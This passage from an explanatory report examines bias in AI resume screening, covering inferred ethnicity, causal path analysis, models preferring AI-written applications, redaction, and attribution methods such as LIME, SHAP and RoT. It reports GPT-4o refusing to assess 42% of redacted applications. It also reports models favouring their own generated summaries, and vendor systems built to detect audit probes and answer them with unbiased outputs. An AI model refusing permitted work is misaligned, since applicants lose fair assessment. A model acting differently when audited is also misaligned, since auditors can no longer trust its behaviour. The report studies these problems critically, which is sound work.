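The published lists of activities suggest another explanation for the order. Seven of the ten Chinese versions include a position of responsibility, such as captain, president or section leader, compared with three of the ten Caucasian versions, one of the ten Indian versions and none of the Malay ones. A model that ranked applicants with leadership experience higher and ignored ethnicity would therefore also have put Chinese applicants first and Caucasian applicants second. Tan and colleagues think suitability for particular jobs is probably not the only explanation, because the order was similar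 in all three types of job. But leadership is an advantage in most jobs, so the similar order is not evidence against the leadership explanation.

A smaller test avoids this problem by keeping only the language line. The researchers repeated the comparisons on 98 jobs, and the version with the Chinese-associated languages won most often with all four models tested. With GPT-5-mini, its win rate was 89.0%, 13.3 points above the lowest group. With Mistral Small, the difference was only 0.8 points. This is better evidence that the models responded to something associated with ethnicity, but Mandarin is also a useful skill in a mostly Chinese city, even for jobs that don't require it.

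### Inferring an attribute is different from using it

Tan and colleagues showed that models can infer ethnicity and that resumes suggesting different ethnic groups get different results, but these findings don't establish that the inference caused the difference. The models guessed ethnicity because they were prompted to make their best guess from stereotypes, an instruction the screening prompt did not include. A model could favor resumes containing "president" or "Mandarin" without connecting either word to an ethnic group.

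Malay applicants would lose out in both cases if fewer of them had those items on their resumes, but the legal question would differ. Responding to inferred ethnicity would resemble disparate treatment. Rewarding Mandarin in every applicant could cause disparate impact, which the employer might be able to justify.

The models Chen and Xiao tested usually recognized an applicant's background, yet they gave minority and Anglo applicants almost identical scores. However, the test could have missed an effect on shortlisting, because every resume met all the mandatory requirements and most of the models advanced every applicant.

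To connect the two claims, researchers could match the activities more closely, for example by comparing the president of a Chinese cultural society with the president of a Malay one. They could also vary the strength of the clues. If the inference causes the gap, the gap should grow as the model's guesses become more accurate and disappear when they are no better than chance.

A sharper test would use a resume with conflicting information, such as one that lists Mandarin but says the applicant is Malay. Adding that statement should make little difference if the model gives credit for Mandarin as a skill, but it should lower the score if the model favors applicants it infers are Chinese. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also suppress its representation of ethnicity and check whether the decision changes.

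### Separating the paths from attribute to score

Causal path analysis divides the effect of an attribute into parts according to how it reaches the decision. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied it to resume screening with three paths:

- **Direct:** sex or race → score
- **Through qualifications:** sex or race → education and work experience → score
- **Through proxies:** sex or race → name and state of residence → score

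Suppose men in an occupation have more years of experience than women and a model gives them higher scores. If the model would give a woman with the same experience the same score, the difference comes through qualifications. If it gives a lower score to resumes with women's first names, the difference comes through a proxy. A direct effect is whatever remains when qualifications and proxies are held constant:

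direct effect = E[score as a man, with the qualifications and proxies of a woman] − E[score as a woman]

Here E means the average over applicants. The three parts add up to the total effect:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications and proxies can influence each other, since the state where people live may affect their education. The size of each part then depends on which one the analyst changes first, so Yu and colleagues calculate the sizes in both orders and average them.

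This analysis needs resumes in which sex, race and qualifications are related as they are in the real population. Ordinary paired-resume tests remove those relationships by design, so Yu and colleagues used US population surveys to generate 60,884 resumes for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers.

Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the resumes as text, from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored them as images, with and without a photo of the applicant. Five jobs, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models per format gave 120 cases.

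The table shows three of them, all with text resumes. Positive numbers favor men, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Job and model | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.08 | +5.25 | +2.03 | −6.21 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03 | −0.88 | +1.63 | −0.78 |
| Schoolteachers, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.83 | +0.05 |

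For software developers, men and women had almost the same average score, but the analysis suggests that men gained about as much through their qualifications as they lost through the other two paths. An auditor who compared only averages could not have detected such offsetting effects. For schoolteachers, nearly all of the small advantage for men came through qualifications.

Yu and colleagues counted an effect as present if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. They found effects through both qualifications and proxies in 53 of the 120 cases. In six cases the difference came only through qualifications, in six only through proxies, and in six the direct and indirect effects canceled each other out. Of the 80 cases without a photo, 49 had a direct effect.

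Those 49 are hard to interpret because the resumes never stated sex or race, so a model could respond to either only through details such as the name. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute and used it. However, their analysis sorted first names into broad groups by sex and age, and called a name male-typical or female-typical if more than 75% of the people with it were of that sex. Names within a group still differ, and the analysis can record a model's response to those differences as a direct effect.

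The method also needs data on men with female-typical names, who are few. This may be why the direct and proxy effects in the accountants' row are large but opposite, and total only about one point. The totals are more reliable. In the text resumes, they ranged from 2.8 points in favor of women to 2.4 in favor of men.

The photo results are easier to understand because a photo usually shows the applicant's sex. When InternVL2-8B scored construction laborers, men had an advantage of 0.07 points without photos and 7.16 points with them. Nearly all of the larger advantage was a direct effect. Adding photos noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 such comparisons. An image generator made the photos, so those of men and women may also have differed in other ways, such as hairstyle or glasses.

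### Who decides which paths are legitimate

Path analysis can't determine whether a path is fair. Yu and colleagues classified education and experience as qualifications and name and state as proxies, but they acknowledge that the right classification depends on the law and the job. State of residence might matter to an employer that needs laborers on site next week. Years of experience may be a poor measure of skill, and counting them penalizes people who took parental leave.

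Some details belong in both categories. Walsh's Spanish has little bearing on how well she would process invoices in an accounts payable department, but it could be a strong qualification if the company has suppliers in Mexico.

The employer first decides which criteria are legitimate when it chooses what to ask for. In the United States, a court may later have to decide whether a requirement with an adverse impact is justified. An auditor who labels education "legitimate" assumes that an education requirement is justified. Moving education or state to the other category would change how much of the gap looks like discrimination, but not the total effect. Auditors should therefore report the total and show how the division changes under other reasonable classifications.

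### Applications written with AI

Screening can also depend on which AI model helped write the application, an unstated attribute that discrimination law does not protect. Removing the applicant's name does not prevent this, because the evidence is in the wording throughout the application.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 resumes people had written before language models were in wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every resume, based on its other sections. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without seeing those sections.

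After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models chose their own summaries more often than the human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o, at 82 points, chose its own about 91% of the time and the human-written one about 9%. In a smaller check with human judges, the three models tested tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human-written ones.

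Much of this seems to be a general preference for AI-written text. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the preference for their own was weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 to 15.5 percentage points after adjustment, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate was entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the screening model. The model then shortlisted four of the ten entries. On average, entries with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The pools contained no summaries by other models, so the simulation can't show how much of the advantage came from using the same model as the employer.

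Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the preference from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B. A majority vote between GPT-4o and two small models reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 30%. Replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also halve the preference, to 41%, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the vote improves screening. An employer would need to know whether the three models together still recognized good candidates.

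In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When they saw only the cover letters, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points.

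Differences of that size can still change a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 candidates with the stronger CVs used Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 with the weaker CVs used DeepSeek V3.2. When everyone used the same writer, about two of the stronger candidates lost their places in the top 25. The mismatch roughly doubled that number, with 1.8 more losing their places on average than when everyone used Llama-3.1-8B.

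Measurable features of the text explained nearly all of the differences between writers. The screening models favored letters that closely matched the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, letters that were easy to read. There was little sign that they also recognized particular writers and favored them for other reasons.

Pagan and colleagues worry that applicants who can't afford a subscription will be at a disadvantage because they will use small models that run on their own computers, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Many could reduce that disadvantage by using the free version of a commercial chatbot instead. People who write without AI may do worse than either group, judging by Xu and colleagues' results.

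### What redaction can and cannot do

Removing a name prevents a model from responding to it, whether the name would have helped or hurt the candidate, and is more reliable than telling the model to ignore it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested both methods on 60 Japanese-format resumes with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. The models scored resumes with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names on a 10-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the names eliminated nearly all the gap.

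That second result follows from the design, because the paired resumes were identical without the names. It confirms that the names caused the gap, but it can't show how well removing names works when men's and women's resumes also differ in hobbies, activities or wording.

GPT-4o also unexpectedly refused to assess 42% of the redacted applications because the privacy software conflicted with its content safety filter. An employer whose system treated a refusal as a rejection would have turned those applicants away for reasons unrelated to their qualifications.

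Redaction software also misses some identifying details. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV-sorting tool already in use, checked what the tool removed from 300 CVs. The tool deleted every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames, which would leave the surname on about ten CVs. Before the auditors fixed a fault, a middle initial could stop the tool from detecting a name at all.

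The missed names probably did little harm in that tool. Changing the name at the top of a CV moved its score by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number. Hiding the applicant's affiliations, which the tool deliberately keeps, moved the score about twice as much as changing the name. The test used invented institutions, so the effect of affiliations could be larger with real universities and employers whose reputations a model has learned.

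An employer could go further and delete languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, this left Gemini 3 Flash almost unable to identify ethnicity. But it would also hide skills that some jobs need, and differences in work history and writing style would remain. All the ethnic groups in that experiment did better with the extra section than without it, so if the software failed to delete the section from some resumes, those applicants could gain an advantage over everyone else.

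## How a screening decision is explained word by word

An employer who rejects an applicant, or an auditor who suspects that a proxy influenced the decision, may want to know which words on the resume led to it. Several methods try to identify these words by giving each token a score, called its token importance. A positive score means the token counted toward acceptance, and a negative score means it counted toward rejection. Software usually displays the scores by coloring the text, for example in green and red. The methods measure a token's contribution differently, so they can give the same word different scores.

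### One resume in eight versions

Suppose Emily Walsh's resume contained only the words "bookkeeper", "payroll" and "volleyball". Keeping or deleting each word gives eight versions of the resume. For each version, the table gives an invented probability that a model would answer "yes" for the accounts payable job. The model's one-word answer is "yes" when the probability is above 0.50.

| Words kept | Probability of "yes" | Answer |
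|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | No |
| Volleyball | 0.08 | No |
| Payroll | 0.46 | No |
| Payroll, volleyball | 0.44 | No |
| Bookkeeper | 0.58 | Yes |
| Bookkeeper, volleyball | 0.56 | Yes |
| Bookkeeper, payroll | 0.64 | Yes |
| All three | 0.62 | Yes |

The simplest method, occlusion, deletes one word at a time from the full resume. Deleting "bookkeeper" lowers the probability by 0.18 and deleting "payroll" lowers it by 0.06, while deleting "volleyball" raises it by 0.02. These scores add up to 0.22, but the three words together raised the probability by 0.52. Occlusion understates the effect of the two job-related words because when one is deleted, the other partly makes up for it.

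### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Submit every copy to the model and record its output, either as a probability or as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger for copies that are closer to the original.
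4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the outputs from the words present. Each word's coefficient is its importance.

The fitted equation is the one that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, g(z) is the linear equation's prediction and π(z) is the weight. The weight is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as more words disappear.

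The choice of σ can change a word's score considerably. If only the full resume and the three versions missing one word had any weight, "payroll" would score 0.06, as it does with occlusion. If all eight versions had equal weight, it would score 0.21. An ordinary σ would give a score in between.

LIME also limits the number of words in the equation to keep the explanation readable. With a limit of two, it would drop "volleyball", the only word that hints at the applicant's sex. An auditor looking for small effects of proxies would need a much higher limit.

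LIME is good at finding large mistakes, including some that an accuracy figure alone would not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was 94% accurate, but the explanation for one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

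### SHAP

SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", uses a game theory formula for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features of an input, such as the words of a resume, as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The method adds the words in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the output.

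Three words have six possible orders. In three of them "payroll" arrives before "bookkeeper" and raises the probability by 0.36. In the other three it arrives afterwards and adds only 0.06. The average is 0.21. The general formula is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here φ_i is the importance of word i and M is the number of words. The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when the resume contains only those words. For "payroll", the four sets are no words, "bookkeeper", "volleyball" and both, so

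φ = ⅓ × 0.36 + ⅙ × 0.06 + ⅙ × 0.36 + ⅓ × 0.06 = 0.21

"Bookkeeper" scores 0.33 and "volleyball" −0.02. The three scores add up to 0.52, exactly the difference between the full resume's 0.62 and the empty one's 0.10. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that no other additive method has it along with two further properties. A missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more.

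Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every version of the resume that can be made by removing words, and a 30-word resume has more than a billion. Practical software therefore scores only a sample of them. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear equation as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

Both methods also depend on how a word is removed. Deleting "payroll" from "ran payroll for 14 staff" leaves "ran for 14 staff", and the model's response to this odd phrase affects the score for "payroll". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes a method called ReAgent that substitutes plausible alternatives instead. Replacing "payroll" with "marketing" gives a normal phrase, but the score for "payroll" then depends partly on how the model rates marketing.

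### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients uses the model's gradients instead of deleting words. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) why the gradient at the original input is not enough. If a function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a screening model is almost certain of "yes", a small change to any one word hardly affects the output.

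The method therefore starts from a baseline with no information, for text usually embeddings made entirely of zeros. It moves in a straight line from there to the real embeddings and averages the gradients on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In this formula, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, x_i is one number in an embedding, F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The gradient averages 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. For text, the software gets a token's score by adding the results for all the numbers in its embedding.

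Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually give a good approximation. The scores should add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the baseline, so comparing the two is a simple way to check whether enough steps were used.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Suppose a model scores applicants by the weaker of two qualifications, and someone has 1 point for education and 3 for experience, so the model outputs 1. Integrated gradients gives education all the credit because education is the lower value all along the path from zero to the applicant's scores. Shapley values give each qualification half the credit because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

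An auditor can use integrated gradients only with access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the method works for them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their main commercial models only through an interface that takes and returns text, so employers and outside auditors cannot compute the gradients.

### Why one-word answers hide most of the information

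LIME and SHAP don't need the model's weights, but they work much better with probabilities than with one-word answers. In the eight-version example, the model answers "yes" whenever "bookkeeper" is present and "no" whenever it is absent. If SHAP receives only these answers, it gives "bookkeeper" a score of 1 and the other two words zero. This hides the small penalty for "volleyball", the kind of effect an auditor would be trying to find.

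Long resumes make this worse because they repeat the same evidence. Walsh's full resume mentions bookkeeping, reconciling accounts, payroll and an accounting degree. A model might still accept her if any one of these were missing, so deleting them one at a time would leave the "yes" unchanged. LIME and SHAP delete many words together, and some of their copies of the resume would get a "no", but working out which missing word was responsible takes many copies.

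Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked GPT-4o to classify product and film reviews as positive or negative and to name the most important words. The model then replaced those words with others chosen to reverse the verdict. Changing three words reversed 93% of the verdicts on product reviews, which averaged 11 words, but only 44% to 46% of those on film reviews, which averaged 213 words, depending on how the researchers asked for the words. The researchers attribute the lower rate to other words in the longer reviews that still supported the original verdict. GPT-4o may also have chosen the wrong words, because a model's account of its own reasons can be inaccurate.

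Some commercial interfaces return the probability of each token with the answer, which solves most of this problem. Without these probabilities, an auditor could submit each version many times at a temperature above zero and measure the share of "yes" answers. Submitting each version 100 times would multiply the cost by 100.

### What it costs to explain 1,000 decisions

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) put the default number of extra model calls at 500 for each SHAP explanation and 5,000 for each LIME explanation. The table shows what those calls would cost for 1,000 resumes, assuming an average of 500 tokens per call and a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, the rate for GPT-4o given in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025). One-word answers would add very little to the cost.

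| Task | Calls to the model | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 1,000 | 500,000 | $1.25 |
| Extra for SHAP | 500,000 | 250 million | $625 |
| Extra for LIME | 5,000,000 | 2.5 billion | $6,250 |

At one call per second, the SHAP explanations would take almost six days and the LIME explanations 58 days, although an employer could shorten this by sending many calls at once. Rawal and colleagues describe these costs as prohibitive. That seems too strong for a company explaining 1,000 decisions with SHAP, but it is fair for a large audit. Gao and colleagues' race test used 48,048 profiles per model, and explaining every decision with SHAP would cost about $30,000 per model on the same assumptions.

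An auditor can reduce the cost by changing the settings. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used a version of SHAP that needed about 440 calls for a loan application with 21 features. The number of calls rises with the number of features, so a resume of 250 words would need about 5,000 with the same settings. Scoring whole lines instead of words is cheaper. Walsh's resume has six parts, a name and five short statements, so there are 64 possible versions. An auditor could submit all 64 and calculate exact Shapley values for about $80 per 1,000 similar resumes. The result would show whether the line about volleyball mattered, but not which word in it did.

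Another way to save money is to explain a cheaper model that gives similar answers, as *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* proposes. But two models can agree on most decisions for different reasons. Rawal and colleagues showed this with data that journalists at The Markup had collected on Amazon's product rankings. They trained five stand-in models to predict which of two products Amazon would rank first, and all five were right 69% to 72% of the time. In the journalists' model, whether Amazon owned the brand accounted for 85% of the total importance. In another model of the same type, it accounted for 26%, and a column of random numbers accounted for 23%. A company could therefore reasonably dispute such an audit by objecting to the choice of stand-in.

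### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues propose a method called Rule of Thumb, or RoT, that makes no extra calls to the screening model. It uses a file of resumes and the decisions the model has already made about them. From this file it learns one equation that estimates the decision by adding up a score for each feature:

C(x) ≈ F(Σ f_j(x_j) + G)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is one applicant's resume, and C(x) is the recorded decision, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
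- x_j is the value of feature j. For text, a feature is a token and its value is the token's embedding.
- f_j(x_j) is the importance of that feature for this applicant.
- G is the starting estimate, before anything is known about the applicant.
- F turns the total into a probability. For yes/no decisions it is the logistic function, F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The total inside the brackets is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A total of zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

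A separate score for every word in the language would require an enormous number of resumes. For text, RoT instead uses the same linear function for all tokens:

f(x_j) = a · x_j + b

Here a is a list of numbers as long as the embedding, b is a single number, and the dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products. Training determines a, b and G. Because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, they receive similar scores, even if one of them is rare in the file.

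Suppose that training gives a = (2, −0.5), b = 0.1 and G = −1.5, and that the embeddings have only two numbers each:

| Word | Embedding | Importance, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | (0.7, 0.2) | 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = +1.4 |
| Payroll | (0.5, 0.4) | 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.9 |
| Volleyball | (0.1, 0.8) | 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.1 |

With no words known, the log-odds are −1.5 and the estimated probability of "yes" is 18%. Learning that the resume contains "payroll" raises the log-odds to −0.6, or 35%. Adding "bookkeeper" raises them to 0.8, or 69%, and adding "volleyball" lowers them to 0.7, or 67%. These percentages estimate how likely the screener is to accept a resume with those words, and are not the probabilities the screening model calculates internally.

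The method's name refers to making a rough estimate from whatever information is available. To make the equation work with partial information, the software hides a random set of features each time it looks at a resume during training. Machine-learning researchers call this technique dropout. The full training objective is to minimize

Σ_J Σ_x p^|J| × (1 − p)^(n − |J|) × ℓ[C(x), F(Σ f_j(x_j) + G)]

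where J is the set of features left visible, |J| is their number, n is the number of features, p is the chance that each one stays visible, and the inner sum covers only the visible features. The loss, ℓ, is a penalty for a poor estimate. When the recorded decision is "yes", it equals minus the natural logarithm of the estimated probability of "yes".

For instance, the software might hide "bookkeeper" and leave the other two words visible. The log-odds are then −1.5 + 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.7, which gives an estimate of 33%. If the screener accepted the resume, the loss is 1.10, compared with 0.40 when all three words are visible. The software adjusts a, b and G slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to another resume and hides a different set of words.

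RoT hides words within its own equation, so the screening model never receives an incomplete resume. The number of decisions RoT needs from the model therefore doesn't depend on how many combinations of words it hides. After training, explaining another decision takes one multiplication and addition per token.

RoT is efficient, but it needs a large file of both acceptances and rejections, so it can't explain a single decision in isolation. Its scores may also be less precise because Rawal and colleagues take the embeddings from language models such as BERT, in which each token's embedding also reflects the words around it. Hiding "bookkeeper" after the embeddings have been calculated therefore leaves traces of it in the embeddings of nearby words, which may receive some of the credit for it.

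### How RoT compared with the other methods

Rawal and colleagues' main comparison used Indian court appeals. A language model trained on such cases predicted whether each appeal would succeed, and four methods scored parts of the text by how much they influenced the prediction. Law students had previously marked the passages they considered important to the judgment. After removing unsuitable cases, the researchers trained RoT on 401 of the remaining 502 and used the other 101 for the comparison.

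The researchers measured agreement with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen marked passage scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect method would get 1, and random scoring should get about 0.5. They gave longer passages more weight.

| Method | Agreement with law students |
|---|---|
| RoT | 0.77 |
| SHAP | 0.74 |
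| Integrated gradients | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.47 |

RoT's lead over SHAP is small. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, RoT scored 0.77 and SHAP 0.76. RoT's lead over LIME and integrated gradients is clearer on both measures.

The comparison has limited relevance to closed models because RoT used embeddings from the court-prediction model itself, which an auditor could not get from a closed commercial model. The researchers also removed every case that the model had predicted wrongly, because the students' marks explained the court's real decision. That was reasonable for this comparison, but it excluded the model's mistakes, which are often the cases where an explanation is most useful.

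Their film-review test is closer to resume screening with a commercial model. GPT-4.1-nano classified 1,600 reviews as positive or negative through OpenAI's interface, and RoT used embeddings from a separate open model. RoT's agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random scores. RoT therefore identified much of what people considered important without access to the model's internals. The researchers did not run SHAP or LIME on these reviews, so the test can't show whether either would have done better.

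RoT's advantage in speed is much larger. On a laptop without a graphics processor, the first court-case explanation took about 19 minutes because it included the training. Each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. SHAP averaged 22 minutes per case. Rawal and colleagues calculate that RoT could produce 13 million additional explanations in the time SHAP needs for one. For all 101 cases, RoT took about 19 minutes, including the training, and SHAP took about 37 hours, roughly 115 times as long.

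With small models and tables of numbers, RoT's speed advantage varied. It was 844 times as fast as SHAP in one test with 800 loan decisions, but only nine times as fast in a diabetes test with 154 patients, where it was barely faster than LIME.

### Sensitivity and predictiveness

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients measure sensitivity, which is how the output changes when a word changes. Integrated gradients does so through small changes to the embeddings. RoT instead measures predictiveness, or how much a word helps someone guess the decision.

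SHAP and RoT can give the same word different scores. Suppose that a model responds only to the word "accounting", but everyone in the file who lists "accounting" also lists "spreadsheets". Deleting "spreadsheets" would never change a decision, so SHAP would give it a score of zero. RoT would give it a positive score because applicants who list it usually get accepted. Now suppose that every applicant lists "English" and that the model would reject anyone who didn't. SHAP would give "English" a high score, but RoT could not, because the word appears on every resume, whether accepted or rejected.

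Rawal and colleagues give a real example in which RoT and SHAP disagree about the direction of an effect. A model estimated that a 30-year-old woman had a 23.5% chance of diabetes. Her age pointed to a lower risk according to RoT but raised the estimate according to SHAP. Both can be correct, because young patients may generally receive low estimates even if changing this patient's age to 30, while keeping her other measurements the same, may raise hers.

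The better method depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs sensitivity, since adding a word that is common in successful resumes won't help if the word doesn't affect the decision. An auditor who wants to know what kinds of people a system selects may prefer predictiveness, especially if the only evidence is a file of past decisions. RoT can also score attributes that the model never received, such as race, gender or political views, if the auditor adds them to the file.

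Predictiveness also has an advantage when a vendor might be dishonest. LIME and SHAP submit artificial inputs, and a vendor could design a system to detect these and give unbiased answers to them. Rawal and colleagues replicated such an attack with models that used race or gender on real records but an irrelevant "foil" feature on artificial ones. In one test, the model used only race from real criminal records to predict whether people would reoffend. LIME ranked the foil as the most important feature for everyone. In the corresponding test of SHAP, the foil ranked first for 91% of people and race for 2%. RoT ranked race first for everyone in both tests.

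Across all ten tests, RoT identified the hidden feature for at least 89% of records. But the attack was designed to fool LIME and SHAP, so these results don't show how well RoT would work against an attack designed to fool it. The data also had a field for race or gender. Detecting the same behavior would be harder in a resume, where proxies for these attributes are scattered through the text.

### Whether the model used the word

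Agreement with human annotators is evidence of an explanation's plausibility, meaning that it looks reasonable to people. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, defines a separate property, faithfulness, as whether the highlighted words influenced the prediction. If a screening model accepted bookkeepers because of fonts or phrases common in their resumes, an explanation that highlighted "payroll" would match a recruiter's opinion but give the wrong reason for the model's decision. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that their court-case scores measure only agreement with law students, not necessarily the quality of the explanations.

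Two common tests of faithfulness remove text and check the model's output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the highlighted words, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else, and a small drop is good:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(highlighted words only)

Removing a word from a resume and testing that word on its own can favor opposite explanations of the same decision. Suppose a resume with the words "bookkeeper", "accounting" and "certified" has a 0.80 probability of "yes". The probability falls only to 0.78 without "bookkeeper", because "accounting" supplies similar evidence, but it falls to 0.60 without "certified". Removal therefore makes "certified" look more important. Testing each word on its own makes "bookkeeper" look more important, because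 it gets 0.55 and "certified" gets 0.20.

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Certified | 0.20 | 0.60 |

"Certified" is the better explanation by the first test, and "bookkeeper" is better by the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of three standard criteria. The third criterion, infidelity, measures how accurately the importance scores predict the change in output when the input changes. The paper argues that the purpose of the explanation should determine the test. For a rejected applicant, the most useful test might be whether changing the highlighted words would have changed the decision.

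The tests also have a technical weakness, since a resume reduced to a few scattered words is unlike anything the model saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of a specified set of edits, and the edited text must resemble the model's training text. By this standard, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of deleting a word. Deletion methods fail the second because they produce unnatural text. RoT avoids unnatural text but doesn't try to predict the effects of edits, so it provides no direct evidence on the first condition.

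Comparisons between methods can also be unfair because, in some tests, words with higher scores are more likely to stay in the text. A method that gives many words high scores therefore keeps more of the resume and may appear better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by making each method keep the same expected amount of text. Even then, some methods did well by finding a few words that were enough to support the answer, and others by identifying a broad set of words that the answer depended on.

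RoT's ability to predict decisions doesn't prove that the model used the highlighted words either, as the "spreadsheets" example illustrates. An auditor who can still query the model could check this on real resumes by replacing a high-scoring word with a natural alternative, submitting both versions and counting how often the decision changes. The auditor would then do the same with low-scoring words. If changing "payroll" reverses no more decisions than changing a word with a score near zero, RoT has probably found a word that accompanies success without causing it. Resumes near the cutoff would be the most informative.

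## Testing attributes that were not given to the model

Emily Walsh's resume doesn't mention politics, but an auditor might know from the voter roll that she is a Republican. If the auditor also knows the other applicants' parties, RoT can score party alongside the words on their resumes. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can't do this because they score only what the model received. Rawal and colleagues used RoT this way to examine race, gender and political orientation in resume screening. They reported that all three had a negligible effect, but the details of their experiment make that result much weaker than it sounds.

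### Adding a fact to the file

The auditor takes a file of resumes and the screener's decisions on them, adds the extra fact about each applicant, and fits RoT's equation to the enlarged file. The screener made its decisions without this fact. If it accepted Republicans less often than the rest of their resumes would predict, "Republican" gets a negative score.

Researchers had studied this problem before, although Rawal and colleagues call this ability unique to RoT. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to measure how an attribute affects a system through related features, even if the system never uses the attribute directly. The method alters the other features until they no longer reveal the attribute, then measures how much the system's accuracy changes. *Disentangling Influence* (2019) extends the audit to images and to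 attributes measured on a continuous scale.

Both of these methods require running the system on altered inputs, while RoT needs only the file, as does a simple comparison of acceptance rates by party, which auditors have always been able to make. Unlike that comparison, RoT scores the attribute for each applicant, on the same scale as the words.

### The experiment with GPT-4.1-nano

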